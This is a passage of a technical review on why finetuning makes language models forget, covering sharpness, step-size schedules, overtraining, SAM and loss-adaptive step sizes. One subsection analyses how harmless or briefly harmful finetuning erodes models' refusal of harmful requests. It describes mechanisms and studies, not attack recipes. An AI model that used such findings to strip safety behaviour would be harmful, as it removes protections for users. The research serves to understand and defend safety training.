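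A lower κ alone can't rule out a difference in distance. We would have to compare ‖u‖ in the same runs to check. Similar distances are plausible, though, because all the finetuning runs used AdamW, whose step length depends little on gradient size.

Another of their experiments controls for distance by replacing finetuning with Gaussian noise of a given strength, added to the pretrained weights. Pretraining loss again rose less in the SAM models, especially after long pretraining. The base model can't influence an optimizer's path here, so the difference must come from how sensitive each model is to the same disturbance. This is good evidence that a given movement causes more forgetting in a sharper model, although random noise doesn't move the weights in the same direction as finetuning.

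### From small perturbations to a whole run

A local approximation can be very accurate near the base weights and still fail to predict forgetting. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) studied individual facts in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. It measured each fact's margin, which is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely alternative. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero.

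They first nudged the weights slightly during finetuning and measured how each margin responded. A linear model built from these responses predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But all five of their preregistered predictions about forgetting, which they based on this linear model, failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had checked the linear model.

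Su and Zhang also derived upper limits on the probability of forgetting each fact. One version assumed a fact's response to a nudge stays the same during the run, and it failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. A more cautious version that allowed the response to change held in all 112 but covered fewer facts.

Their linear model is simpler than the quadratic formula and describes LoRA finetuning with SGD. But the quadratic formula also relies on derivatives measured at the base checkpoint, and adding more derivatives there can't determine what happens outside the region where the approximation holds. The problem may be worse with Adam, since changes in the margins were no longer proportional to the size of a nudge after about ten Adam steps.

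### Equal learning at different costs

The finetuning optimizer can also change how much a model forgets for a given amount of learning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2-small with either AdamW or Muon and finetuned both versions on mathematics, instructions and code. After tuning the step size, they found the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when finetuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. SGD could also learn the new tasks reasonably well, but caused much more forgetting for the same improvement.

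They explain this with the quadratic formula, applied to one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and let δ be the gradient of the pretraining loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to W is then δxᵀ. If we approximate the Hessian by the average product of these gradients with themselves, changing W by ΔW costs about

½E[(δᵀΔWx)²]

where the average is over pretraining text. An update is therefore cheap if it has little effect on the inputs x that this text produces, or if it changes the layer's output only in ways that hardly affect the loss. Pretraining with AdamW gave sparser inputs than pretraining with Muon, and Liu and colleagues argue that each optimizer's updates suit the inputs that it helped to create.

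*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also compares optimizers at equal finetuning loss. Finetuning with Muon-based methods raised the pretraining loss about 1.6 times as much as AdamW did in a GPT-2-sized model, and 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M. Switching optimizers between pretraining and finetuning may explain part of this difference.

These comparisons don't tell us whether the costlier runs moved further or moved in steeper directions, which would require measuring both ‖u‖ and κ.

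### Can sharpness increase both drift and cost?

Rofin and colleagues argue that sharper models forget more because their features drift more, while Watts and colleagues argue that the same movement of the weights causes more forgetting in a sharper model. Both can be right if the same movement changes a sharper model's representations more.

We have reason to expect this, because ½uᵀHu is roughly the KL divergence between a well-trained model's predictions before and after a small displacement u, by the same argument as for the noise-based sharpness estimate. High curvature along u therefore means that the model's outputs on pretraining text are sensitive to movement along u. Except for changes in the final layer, this movement affects the outputs through the internal representations, so we would often see more feature drift as well.

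The same drift can cause different amounts of forgetting. Take a network with one hidden value, h = w₁, and one output, w₂h. If finetuning raises w₁ by 0.1, h also rises by 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss on the old task rises from zero to 0.005 when w₂ is 1, and to 0.5 when w₂ is 10. The weight and the hidden representation change by the same amount in both cases, but the forgetting differs by a factor of 100. Measures of drift such as the mean principal angle can't detect this difference, because it comes from how strongly the output depends on h.

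The two accounts could still differ on how far the weights move, because a sharper model may overshoot and take a longer path to the same finetuning loss. To test this, we could finetune sharp and flat models to the same loss and compare their net displacements, then rescale the displacements to the same length and measure the pretraining loss again.

### Basins in benchmark scores

Forgetting can look different when we measure it by benchmark scores instead of loss. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model in random directions and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The researchers call this stable region a basin.

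The flat floor of the basin appears because the benchmark scores only whether each answer is right, and a model can become less confident without changing its answers. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probabilities of the answers, the surface was smooth and had no distinct floor. A small movement can therefore count as forgetting on one kind of benchmark but not on the other.

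The direction of movement matters here too. When they searched for the most harmful direction, every ability collapsed at the shortest distance they tested. They also examined three finetuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling each displacement to the length of the random ones:

- **Official finetuning for long documents:** The surface looked much like the one along random directions.
- **One epoch on Alpaca, a set of general instructions:** The basin was narrower and its sides were steeper.
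- **Ten steps on harmful examples:** Refusals collapsed quickly, while the other abilities held up.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage any finetuning can do. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be the average score of the noisy model. After a displacement u, the average noisy score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖u‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The limit exists because the clouds of noise around the old and new weights overlap, by an amount that depends only on ‖u‖/σ.

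For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, they found that p is at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The score is then guaranteed to be at least 0.61 after a displacement of length 0.003, but only at least 0.24 after one of length 0.006. Finetuning moves weights much further. In the earlier estimate for a model with a billion weights, 500 AdamW steps of pure noise at η = 10⁻⁵ gave a displacement of about 7, at which the guaranteed score is practically zero.

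The noise itself is far longer than that, with a typical length of about 250 for 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003. The model tolerates such a large movement because nearly all random directions are harmless, whereas the guarantee must also cover the worst direction. Chen and colleagues' basins therefore describe typical directions, but they can't guarantee that a particular finetuning run is safe.

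They also found that basins widen during pretraining and are larger in larger models, and they suggest that longer pretraining could make models more robust. This seems to conflict with the rising curvature that Watts and colleagues measured. One possible explanation is that longer training increases the margins between right and wrong answers, so a model could move further before its answers change, even while its loss rises faster. Measuring benchmark scores and pretraining loss along the same displacements, for checkpoints of different ages, would test this explanation.

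### Relative critical sharpness and data mixing

Kalra and colleagues use a measure that includes the slope of the pretraining loss, which the quadratic formula leaves out. Let Δθ be an update direction computed from loss L₂, such as the finetuning loss. The relative critical step size is the smallest η for which the update raises another loss, L₁:

L₁(θ − ηΔθ) > L₁(θ)

Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by this step size. If g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of L₁, and the update initially lowers L₁, the second-order expansion gives

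relative critical sharpness ≈ ΔθᵀH₁Δθ / Δθᵀg₁

The numerator measures how strongly L₁ curves upward along the update, and the denominator measures how quickly the update initially lowers L₁. If the numerator is 4, raising the denominator from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers relative critical sharpness from 400 to 40, although the surface is no flatter. If the denominator is zero or negative and L₁ curves upward, even a tiny step raises L₁.

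Kalra and colleagues used this measure to estimate how much pretraining data to mix into further training of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the weights fixed at the final pretraining checkpoint, computed updates from mixtures of web text and mathematics, and measured the relative critical sharpness of several losses for each mixture.

When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks. Adding web text lowered the sharpness for most tasks. When the mixture was almost entirely web text, sharpness rose for mathematics and for the benchmarks GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, where the model could take the largest step without raising any of the losses.

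The model was then trained on a billion tokens at each of several web shares and constant step sizes. The best compromise between GSM8K and MMLU was a web share of about 0.6 with a step size of η = 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the prediction.

The two benchmarks responded differently to leaving the pretrained basin, which here means taking steps large enough to raise the pretraining loss. GSM8K scores were highest outside the basin, with large steps and little web text, while MMLU scores held up best inside it. This is probably because the base model still had a lot to learn about mathematics, so the benefit of new learning outweighed the damage from leaving the basin. In the original OLMo-2 training, GSM8K accuracy jumped from 25% to 58% within the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training. MMLU had improved steadily throughout pretraining, so it relied more on knowledge that the model already had and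 could lose.

The close match between 0.6 and 0.7 is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of datasets. The prediction is also based on single steps from the base checkpoint, while the training run took 16,000 steps. For OLMo-2's full mid-training data, the same method suggests a web share of about 0.6, compared with the 0.47 that the developers used. Kalra and colleagues have not yet trained a model on that mix to test the prediction.

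Mixing in pretraining data (replay) can keep working after the first step because it gives the optimizer a gradient from the pretraining loss. If the weights move up a steep part of that loss, the gradient grows and pushes them back down. Replay can therefore reduce forgetting by changing the direction of movement, even if the base model is just as sharp. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models, and that text the model generates itself works as well as the original data.

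Replaying pretraining data during finetuning can also improve performance on the new task. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), this benefit was largest when the finetuning data was very different from the pretraining data, and it disappeared when pretraining had already included most of the new task's data.

### Curvature and the loss of safety behavior

Finetuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is surprising if refusal depends on only a few directions in weight space, because a random displacement has, on average, only a fraction d/n of its squared length in any d directions out of n. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that fraction is one millionth.

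Finetuning displacements are not random, however. Max Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that curvature can steer finetuning into sensitive directions even if it starts out perpendicular to them. Let g and H now be the gradient and Hessian of the finetuning loss. After a short time t, gradient flow has moved the weights by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

Even if g has no component in a sensitive direction, Hg can have one. The movement in that direction then grows as t². Forgetting grows with the square of the movement, so it grows as t⁴.

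For example, let g = (1, 0), and let H have 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then Hg = (1, 0.5), and the weights move 0.25t² along the second axis. If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along that axis, the damage is about 0.0003 at t = 0.1 and 0.005 at t = 0.2, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. A method that checks only the first gradient for overlap with sensitive directions would miss this damage.

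The argument requires three conditions: a small set of steep directions for safety, almost no initial movement along them, and enough coupling through H to bend the path towards them. Springer and colleagues found evidence of the first condition in language models, but they did not measure the coupling because that would take too much compute.

With full finetuning, the measured overlap between completed weight changes and the sensitive directions generally separated datasets that weakened safety from those that did less damage. With LoRA, it didn't do so reliably. A large overlap at the end of finetuning supports the idea that moving in some directions does more damage, but it doesn't show that the path started outside the sensitive directions and curved into them.

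With Adam, the path may overlap with the sensitive directions from the first step, because the preconditioner can cause an overlap without any contribution from curvature. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.1) and the sensitive direction is (−0.1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step moves both weights equally, along (1, 1), so its component along the sensitive direction is about 63% of the step's length.

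The sensitive directions may also change during finetuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that safety training flattens the curvature associated with refusal, and that a small amount of harmless finetuning sharpens it again in the last layers. They argue that the model still represents harmful requests internally but no longer reliably connects those representations to a refusal. This would explain why a few safety examples can restore refusal.

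The renewed sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the squared gradients of the refusal's log probability, which grow as the model becomes less certain to refuse. If the probability p of a refusal token falls from 99% to 90%, the squared gradient with respect to that token's score, (1 − p)², rises a hundredfold. To tell which came first, we would need to measure the curvature often during finetuning and check whether it rises before the model starts to comply.

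## How pretraining sets the sharpness that finetuning starts from

If a sharp base checkpoint forgets more, we need to know what makes it sharp. The two main possible causes are step-size decay during pretraining and the number of tokens the model trains on. Their effects are hard to separate because in most pretraining runs the step size falls as the model trains on more tokens.

### The argument from step-size decay

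Rofin and colleagues blame decay. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Lowering the step size η raises the stability threshold.
2. Networks tend to sharpen while they are below the threshold, so sharpness rises to follow it.
3. The sharper checkpoint is more sensitive to later changes in its weights, including those made by finetuning.

Sharpness should therefore level off while η is constant, however many more tokens the model sees, and start rising again when η falls.

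One gap in the argument is that language models train with Adam, whose threshold applies to preconditioned sharpness. If gradients shrink by half late in training, preconditioned sharpness doubles, so it could rise with the threshold without the Hessian getting any sharper.

Also, most of the tests measure average curvature, by adding random noise to the weights or estimating the Hessian's trace, while the threshold limits curvature only in the sharpest directions. The tests are therefore weaker evidence for the first two steps than for the third.

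The threshold is also only a ceiling. Raising it lets a network sharpen but doesn't determine how far or how fast it will.

### Catastrophic overtraining

The argument is meant to explain a finding by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, and finetuned each one on instructions. The base model's benchmark scores kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens, but the finetuned models' scores did not.

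After finetuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit after finetuning. Springer and colleagues tuned the finetuning step size separately for each checkpoint and averaged three runs, so a badly chosen step size is unlikely to explain the decline.

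Finetuning the same checkpoints to answer questions about images produced a different pattern. Longer pretraining kept improving performance on the new task, but the later checkpoints lost more of their ability on text benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, this loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining.

For OLMo-1B, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B models up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because the larger models were trained on far less data for their size, about 430 tokens per weight compared with 2,500. If the turning point depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-weight model would reach it only after about 17 trillion tokens. Nobody has shown that it depends on the ratio, so the 7B result could also mean that larger models are less susceptible.

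The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single run whose step size fell over time, so the later checkpoints had both seen more tokens and trained with smaller steps. Springer and colleagues recognised that this mixed the two effects and trained their own models to separate them.

### The controlled models

These models had 15 to 90 million weights and trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each had its own cosine schedule that lowered η to zero, so all finished at the same step size.

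Springer and colleagues first tested pretrained checkpoints without finetuning them. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread that each weight had at initialization, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on pretraining text. For noise of a given strength, the rise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. The noise moves every checkpoint by the same distance, so longer pretraining must have made the same movement more harmful.

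Progressive sensitivity leads to overtraining once the damage grows faster than the base model improves. Suppose a model trained on T billion tokens has a loss of 3 + 4/T, and noise adds 0.01T. The total falls until T = 20 and then rises. Near a minimum, the damage is proportional to the variance of the noise, so doubling the noise's standard deviation raises the added loss to 0.04T and moves the turning point to T = 10. Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models, and the turning point came earlier when the noise was stronger.

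Finetuning at a fixed step size gave similar results on mathematics, code and question answering. The rise in pretraining perplexity grew with the number of pretraining tokens, and larger finetuning steps brought the turning point earlier. With large enough steps, longer pretraining also worsened results on the finetuning task. Models finetuned at the same step size can move different distances, so the noise test is the cleaner evidence about sensitivity.

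### What happens when the step size falls

Critical sharpness rose over most of OLMo-2 7B's pretraining, but the step size fell as the token count grew, so it's unclear whether step-size decay or training on more tokens caused the rise. The same is true of the sharpening that Kalra and colleagues observed during mid-training.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule is more informative because η stays constant while the number of training tokens grows. Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of checkpoints from five language models by adding noise to the weights. Two of these models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained with such a schedule. In both, sharpness stayed steady while η was constant and rose steeply once η began to fall.

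They then finetuned each SmolLM3 checkpoint for 500 steps. Forgetting increased suddenly at the point in pretraining where η started to fall. Feature drift, measured by the mean principal angle, also stayed constant until then and rose during the cooldown.

Three quantities changed at the same moment. The SmolLM3 developers chose that moment, so the timing can't be explained simply by the model happening to mature then. But developers often also change the data mixture for the cooldown, and new data could affect sharpness too. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a causal link is correlational.

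They tried to test the link directly by continuing pretraining from the SmolLM3 checkpoint at 3.8 million steps for another 2,000 steps in two runs. One kept η at 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. The other kept it there for 1,000 steps and then lowered it linearly to zero. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second run, but it followed a similar curve in both and, if anything, fell slightly.

Rofin and colleagues offer two explanations. They trained on DCLM, a public collection of web text, instead of SmolLM3's original mixture, and the switch may have disturbed the sharpness. The run may also have been too short. They stopped at 2,000 steps because it had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs.

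The second explanation is plausible. Yano and colleagues pretrained a model with a billion weights, using a cooldown of 20,000 steps. The sum of η over the cooldown, which roughly measures how far AdamW can move the weights, was about 3 in that run and 0.1 in the SmolLM3 test. If sharpness has to build up gradually, it had about a thirtieth of the opportunity to do so in the SmolLM3 test. The SmolLM3 result still counts against the idea that sharpness closely tracks the threshold, because the threshold rose without limit as η approached zero and sharpness did not respond.

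### Pretraining without decay

Yano and colleagues provide a better test of causation because they varied the schedule and kept the data and token count the same. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 350 and 500 billion tokens. One version of each model kept η at its peak after warmup. Six others lowered it on a cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedule, to either zero or 10% of the peak.

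Sharpness in the 1B models was measured by estimating the trace of the Hessian H. The estimate is the average of zᵀHz over 50 random vectors z whose entries are 1 or −1, which isolates the trace as averaging over Gaussian noise does.

The models with decay ended with a trace about two to three times that of the model without decay. In the warmup-stable-decay runs, the trace rose during the cooldown. This is good evidence that decay raises average curvature. The increase also appeared on validation text from both the pretraining and the finetuning data. The finetuning data matters here because its loss limits the finetuning step size.

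But the increase was much smaller than the change in the threshold. Cutting η to 10% of its peak raises the threshold tenfold, and cutting it to zero removes the limit. Decay seems to have allowed the models to sharpen, but not to have determined by how much. The steepest directions could have sharpened more than the average, but we can't tell from the trace whether they did.

Yano and colleagues then finetuned every model on Tülu 3 at a range of step sizes and kept the step size that gave the best AlpacaEval score. In the table, "best with decay" is the best of the six decaying schedules, chosen separately for each row.

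| | 1B, no decay | 1B, best with decay | 8B, no decay | 8B, best with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining validation loss | 2.431 | 2.360 | 2.119 | 1.992 |
| AlpacaEval after finetuning | 84.0 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| TruthfulQA after finetuning | 43.4 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| MMLU after finetuning | 35.9 | 36.7 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| Average after finetuning | 54.4 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

The models trained without decay had a clearly worse pretraining loss but slightly better average scores after finetuning. The improvement was 0.3 points at 1B, which could easily be noise, and 1.1 points at 8B, which is more convincing. The models without decay also scored higher when Yano and colleagues added a mid-training stage or trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens.

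The gains in these averages came from tests of following instructions and avoiding common falsehoods, so they don't show that the models forgot less. On MMLU, which relies most on knowledge from pretraining, the best models with decay stayed ahead.

The 8B models with mid-training give a more direct comparison. Two of them had the same pretraining without decay, but in mid-training one kept η constant and the other lowered it to zero. Both did best with a finetuning step size of 10⁻⁶, so step size can't explain their different results. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, finetuning lowered the constant-η model's score by 13.3 points, from 49.7 to 36.4, and the decayed model's by 18.0 points, from 50.6 to 32.6. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the two models scored almost the same before finetuning, but afterward the constant-η model scored 54.7 and the decayed model 34.5.

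The constant-η model beat the best alternative by about 1.1 points on the average of seven benchmarks, but without GSM8K the two would have been level. The constant-η model scored lower on AlpacaEval and MMLU. Removing decay may therefore protect some abilities much more than others.

Among the 1B models without mid-training, the best finetuning step size was 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the model without decay and 10⁻⁴ for all six models with it. This threefold difference is about what we would expect if the best step size were inversely proportional to sharpness, though the step sizes tried were too far apart for a precise comparison. The relationship did not hold for the 8B models after mid-training, where the model without decay did best at 10⁻⁶ and several sharper models did best at 10⁻⁵ or more.

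Yano and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.709, across seven 1B models, between the trace before finetuning and the average score afterwards. A correlation that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Most of the contrast they describe is between the one model without decay and the rest, so the correlation adds little to the direct comparison.

### Higher peaks and shorter cooldowns

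Developers can also keep decay and change the rest of the schedule. Watts and colleagues did this with models of 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. They finetuned each base model at many step sizes and plotted each run's finetuning loss against its pretraining loss. The best runs form a frontier, which shows how little a model can forget while learning a given amount.

They first varied the peak step size from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. A peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the best base model, but higher peaks gave better frontiers on StarCoder. The highest peak also reduced the damage from quantization, which rounds the weights to a few bits each to save memory. Rounding moves the weights without training, so this benefit can't come from a different finetuning path.

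In the warmup-stable-decay runs, the step size η always fell to 10% of its peak, so a tenfold higher peak also meant a tenfold higher final step size. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the early large steps or the larger final steps caused the difference.

Their second experiment fixed both values and changed the length of the cooldown. The base model was best with a cooldown of 20% of training, but finetuning on StarCoder worked best after a cooldown of 5%, the shortest they tried. If sharpness simply rose to the final threshold, the length of the cooldown would not have mattered, since the threshold was the same in every run. The result makes more sense if sharpness builds up over the time spent at small step sizes. That would also help explain why 1,000 steps of decay had no visible effect on SmolLM3.

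In an earlier version of the work, Watts and colleagues found that a warmup-stable-decay schedule caused less forgetting than a cosine schedule. This fits the same account, because a cosine schedule starts lowering η much sooner.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) targets sharpness directly by looking for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each update has two steps. With g the gradient at the current weights θ and ρ a small fixed distance, SAM first moves uphill:

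ε = ρg/‖g‖

It then computes a new gradient at θ + ε, returns to θ and uses the new gradient to go downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ + ε)

To see why this favours flat regions, take the valley from the explanation of self-stabilization, with loss ½S(z)x². Here z is the position along the floor, x the distance from the middle and S(z) the steepness of the walls. When x is small, the uphill step goes almost straight up the wall, so x becomes about x + ρ. The slope along the floor at that point is

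½S′(z)(x + ρ)²

instead of ½S′(z)x². With x = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, it is 36 times as large, and it points the update towards the part of the valley with gentler walls. In ordinary training, oscillations produce this push, but they die down when η becomes small. SAM keeps the push going, which makes it well suited to the cooldown.

Watts and colleagues used SAM with ρ = 0.05 and passed the second gradient to AdamW. SAM requires two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the compute. They expected SAM with small batches to lower the trace of the Hessian rather than λmax, so the intervention, like most of the measurements, mainly concerns average curvature.

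In the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, finetuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and only 0.1 after SAM, at the same finetuning loss. SAM also reduced forgetting when the models were finetuned on the other four datasets. The benefit was smallest on Tülu 3, probably because its text is closest to the pretraining data. On StarCoder, the benefit grew as pretraining increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens.

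SAM often gave a slightly worse base model, so it might have reduced forgetting only by slowing training, as early stopping would. To check this, Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43. The SAM models kept improving over the same range. This is strong evidence that fitting the pretraining data better doesn't have to cause overtraining.

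Using SAM only for the cooldown, the last 10% of training, gave much of the benefit of using it throughout pretraining and added about 10% to the compute.

### SAM in OLMo-2-1B

Watts and colleagues tested this lower-compute method on OLMo-2-1B, starting from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. They mid-trained two copies on 50 billion tokens while lowering η linearly, one with AdamW and the other with SAM. Before finetuning, the AdamW copy averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM copy 42.9.

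They then finetuned both copies to matching losses and measured how far the benchmark average fell below 43.2. With SAM, it fell 31% less after finetuning on MetaMath and 22% less on StackMathQA, both mathematics datasets, and 35% less on Tülu 3.

Watts and colleagues contradict themselves about a fourth dataset, MusicPile, which contains text about music. In their results, they say the SAM model is more robust on all four datasets but give figures only for the other three. In their conclusion, they say SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. None of their tables lists scores after finetuning on MusicPile, and the project's website leaves it out of the headline result. The statement in the conclusion is specific and counts against their own method, so it is safer to treat the benefit as established on three of the four datasets. The exception is odd because, in the small models, the benefit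 on MusicPile was among the largest.

Quantization to 4 bits lowered the AdamW copy's average by 4.3 points, to 38.9. The SAM copy scored 40.6, which is 2.6 points below the same reference point, a 40% smaller fall. About four-fifths of the difference between the two quantized models came from one of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K, where the AdamW copy dropped from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM copy from 42.5 to 35.2. Yano and colleagues also saw their largest effect on GSM8K, so mathematical reasoning may be unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights.

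The two copies were pretrained on the same data, for the same number of tokens and with the same step-size schedule, so neither token count nor step-size decay can explain why one forgot more. Sharpness is the natural explanation, but Watts and colleagues measured curvature only in their 60-million-weight models, and SAM could have changed the larger model in other ways.

### Decay or token count

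Rofin and colleagues conclude that step-size decay, rather than the token budget alone, drives overtraining. Controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues seem to contradict this, because sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every model ended at a step size of zero.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because Springer and colleagues matched the final step size across runs but not the time spent near it. A cosine schedule that falls to zero spends about the last 20% of training below a tenth of its peak, which is 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 26 billion tokens in a run of 128 billion. If sharpness builds up gradually at small steps, the longer run has 32 times as many tokens in which to sharpen.

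The token sweep of Watts and colleagues has another confound, because they tuned the peak step size for each token budget and the best peak fell as the budget grew. For the 60-million-weight models, it fell from 10⁻³ at 12 billion tokens to 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 192 billion. Lower peaks also led to more forgetting at a fixed budget, so some of the apparent effect of extra tokens may come from smaller steps.

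The flat stretch in SmolLM3 is the best evidence that more training tokens are not enough on their own to raise sharpness. If its original batches were about 2 million tokens, like those in the later test, the model had trained on roughly 2,500 tokens per weight by step 3.8 million, about the ratio at which overtraining began to degrade OLMo-1B. Yet SmolLM3's estimated sharpness and its feature drift in finetuning had stayed level while η was constant.

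Token count may also matter when η does not decay. Yano and colleagues trained 1B models at constant η on 350 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The longer run produced a base model with a higher average benchmark score (60.7 compared with 58.0), but after finetuning that model scored lower on MMLU (34.5 compared with 35.9) and TruthfulQA (38.7 compared with 43.4). Overtraining would produce this pattern. However, the longer run used batches four times as large, and it ended with a higher validation loss despite its better benchmark scores, which suggests that the setups differed in other ways. Yano and colleagues did not design the runs for this comparison, so it is only weak evidence.

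The two accounts may also be compatible. Training on more tokens could sharpen a network further unless a large step size prevents it. Long training at constant η would then do little harm, and decay would do more harm the longer it lasted. On this view, Springer and colleagues saw sensitivity grow with tokens because their longer runs also had longer periods at small step sizes.

A single warmup-stable-decay run could separate the effect of learning-rate decay from that of the tokens seen before it. Researchers could branch off cooldowns after, say, 12, 48 and 192 billion tokens, using the same peak learning rate, data mixture and number of cooldown steps. If only decay matters, all the branches should be equally sensitive to noise and forget equally in finetuning. If the earlier tokens matter too, later branches should be more sensitive and forget more. Varying the cooldown length at each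 branch point would show whether time spent at small step sizes accounts for the rest.

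## Other explanations and cases that do not fit

A sharp base checkpoint is only one possible reason large finetuning steps cause forgetting. The loss on the finetuning data, the source of that data and the spare capacity of the network could also matter. In at least one experiment, a smaller step size did more damage than a larger one.

### Limiting forgetting by the training loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive an upper limit on how much one finetuning step can damage old abilities. They assume plain SGD and a network whose derivatives stay within fixed limits. The argument runs as follows:

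1. Take an old question and its correct answer. Suppose the gradient of the answer's log probability is never longer than G, and its curvature never exceeds H. A step of length d can then lower the log probability by at most Gd + ½Hd².
2. An SGD step has length η‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the finetuning loss on the current batch.
3. For a single token, g equals Jᵀ(p − q). Here p lists the model's probabilities for every possible token, q has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and J describes how the model's scores for the tokens respond to the weights. If J never stretches a vector by more than a factor of M, then ‖g‖ is at most M‖p − q‖.
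4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, implies that ‖p − q‖ is at most √(2L), where L is the loss on that token. The same limit holds for the average over a batch.

Putting these together gives

forgetting per step ≤ GMη√(2L) + HM²η²L

When η is small, the first term is the larger one, so the limit is roughly proportional to η√L. A high-loss batch could therefore do more damage than a low-loss batch at the same step size. Prashant and colleagues respond with a schedule called FINCH, which keeps η√L roughly constant:

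η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max)

L̄ is a running average of the batch loss, ε is a tiny constant, and η_max, the cap on the step size, is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If η_base is 10⁻⁵, the step size is 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a loss of 4 and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.25. It reaches the cap at a loss of 0.04. The step size therefore rises as the model learns, whereas a cosine schedule lowers it.

They tested FINCH with AdamW on several tasks. In one, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, had to learn facts about 200 fictional authors:

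| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Standard finetuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Standard finetuning, small step size | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

FINCH learned almost as much as standard finetuning with no average loss on the general benchmarks. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, still fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 for standard finetuning.

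The comparison with small steps is less conclusive, because the small-step model may have needed more training. Prashant and colleagues chose the largest step size that kept the average drop on validation benchmarks below 2 points, and trained for at most five epochs (passes through the data). With 3,600 training examples and batches of at least 16, that is no more than 1,125 steps. Small steps came much closer to standard finetuning on another task, teaching Llama-3-8B to follow instructions in Galician. The small-step model's Galician matched or beat the original model's in 94.0% of comparisons, against 97.0% for standard finetuning, and the average drop was 1.8 points instead of 8.5.

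### Does the loss replace curvature?

The bound doesn't explain why FINCH works with AdamW. The bound depends on the loss only through the length of the gradient, which hardly affects AdamW's step length.

An experiment with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set maximum, illustrates the difference. When Prashant and colleagues lowered the maximum from 1 to 0.01 on the author task, the average drop on the general benchmarks shrank only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, as we would expect with AdamW. Learning fell noticeably only at a maximum of 0.001. A gradient of that length over 4 billion weights has a typical entry of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is close enough to the usual value of AdamW's ε, 10⁻⁸, for ε to start shortening the steps. Very strong clipping therefore probably amounts to lowering the step size.

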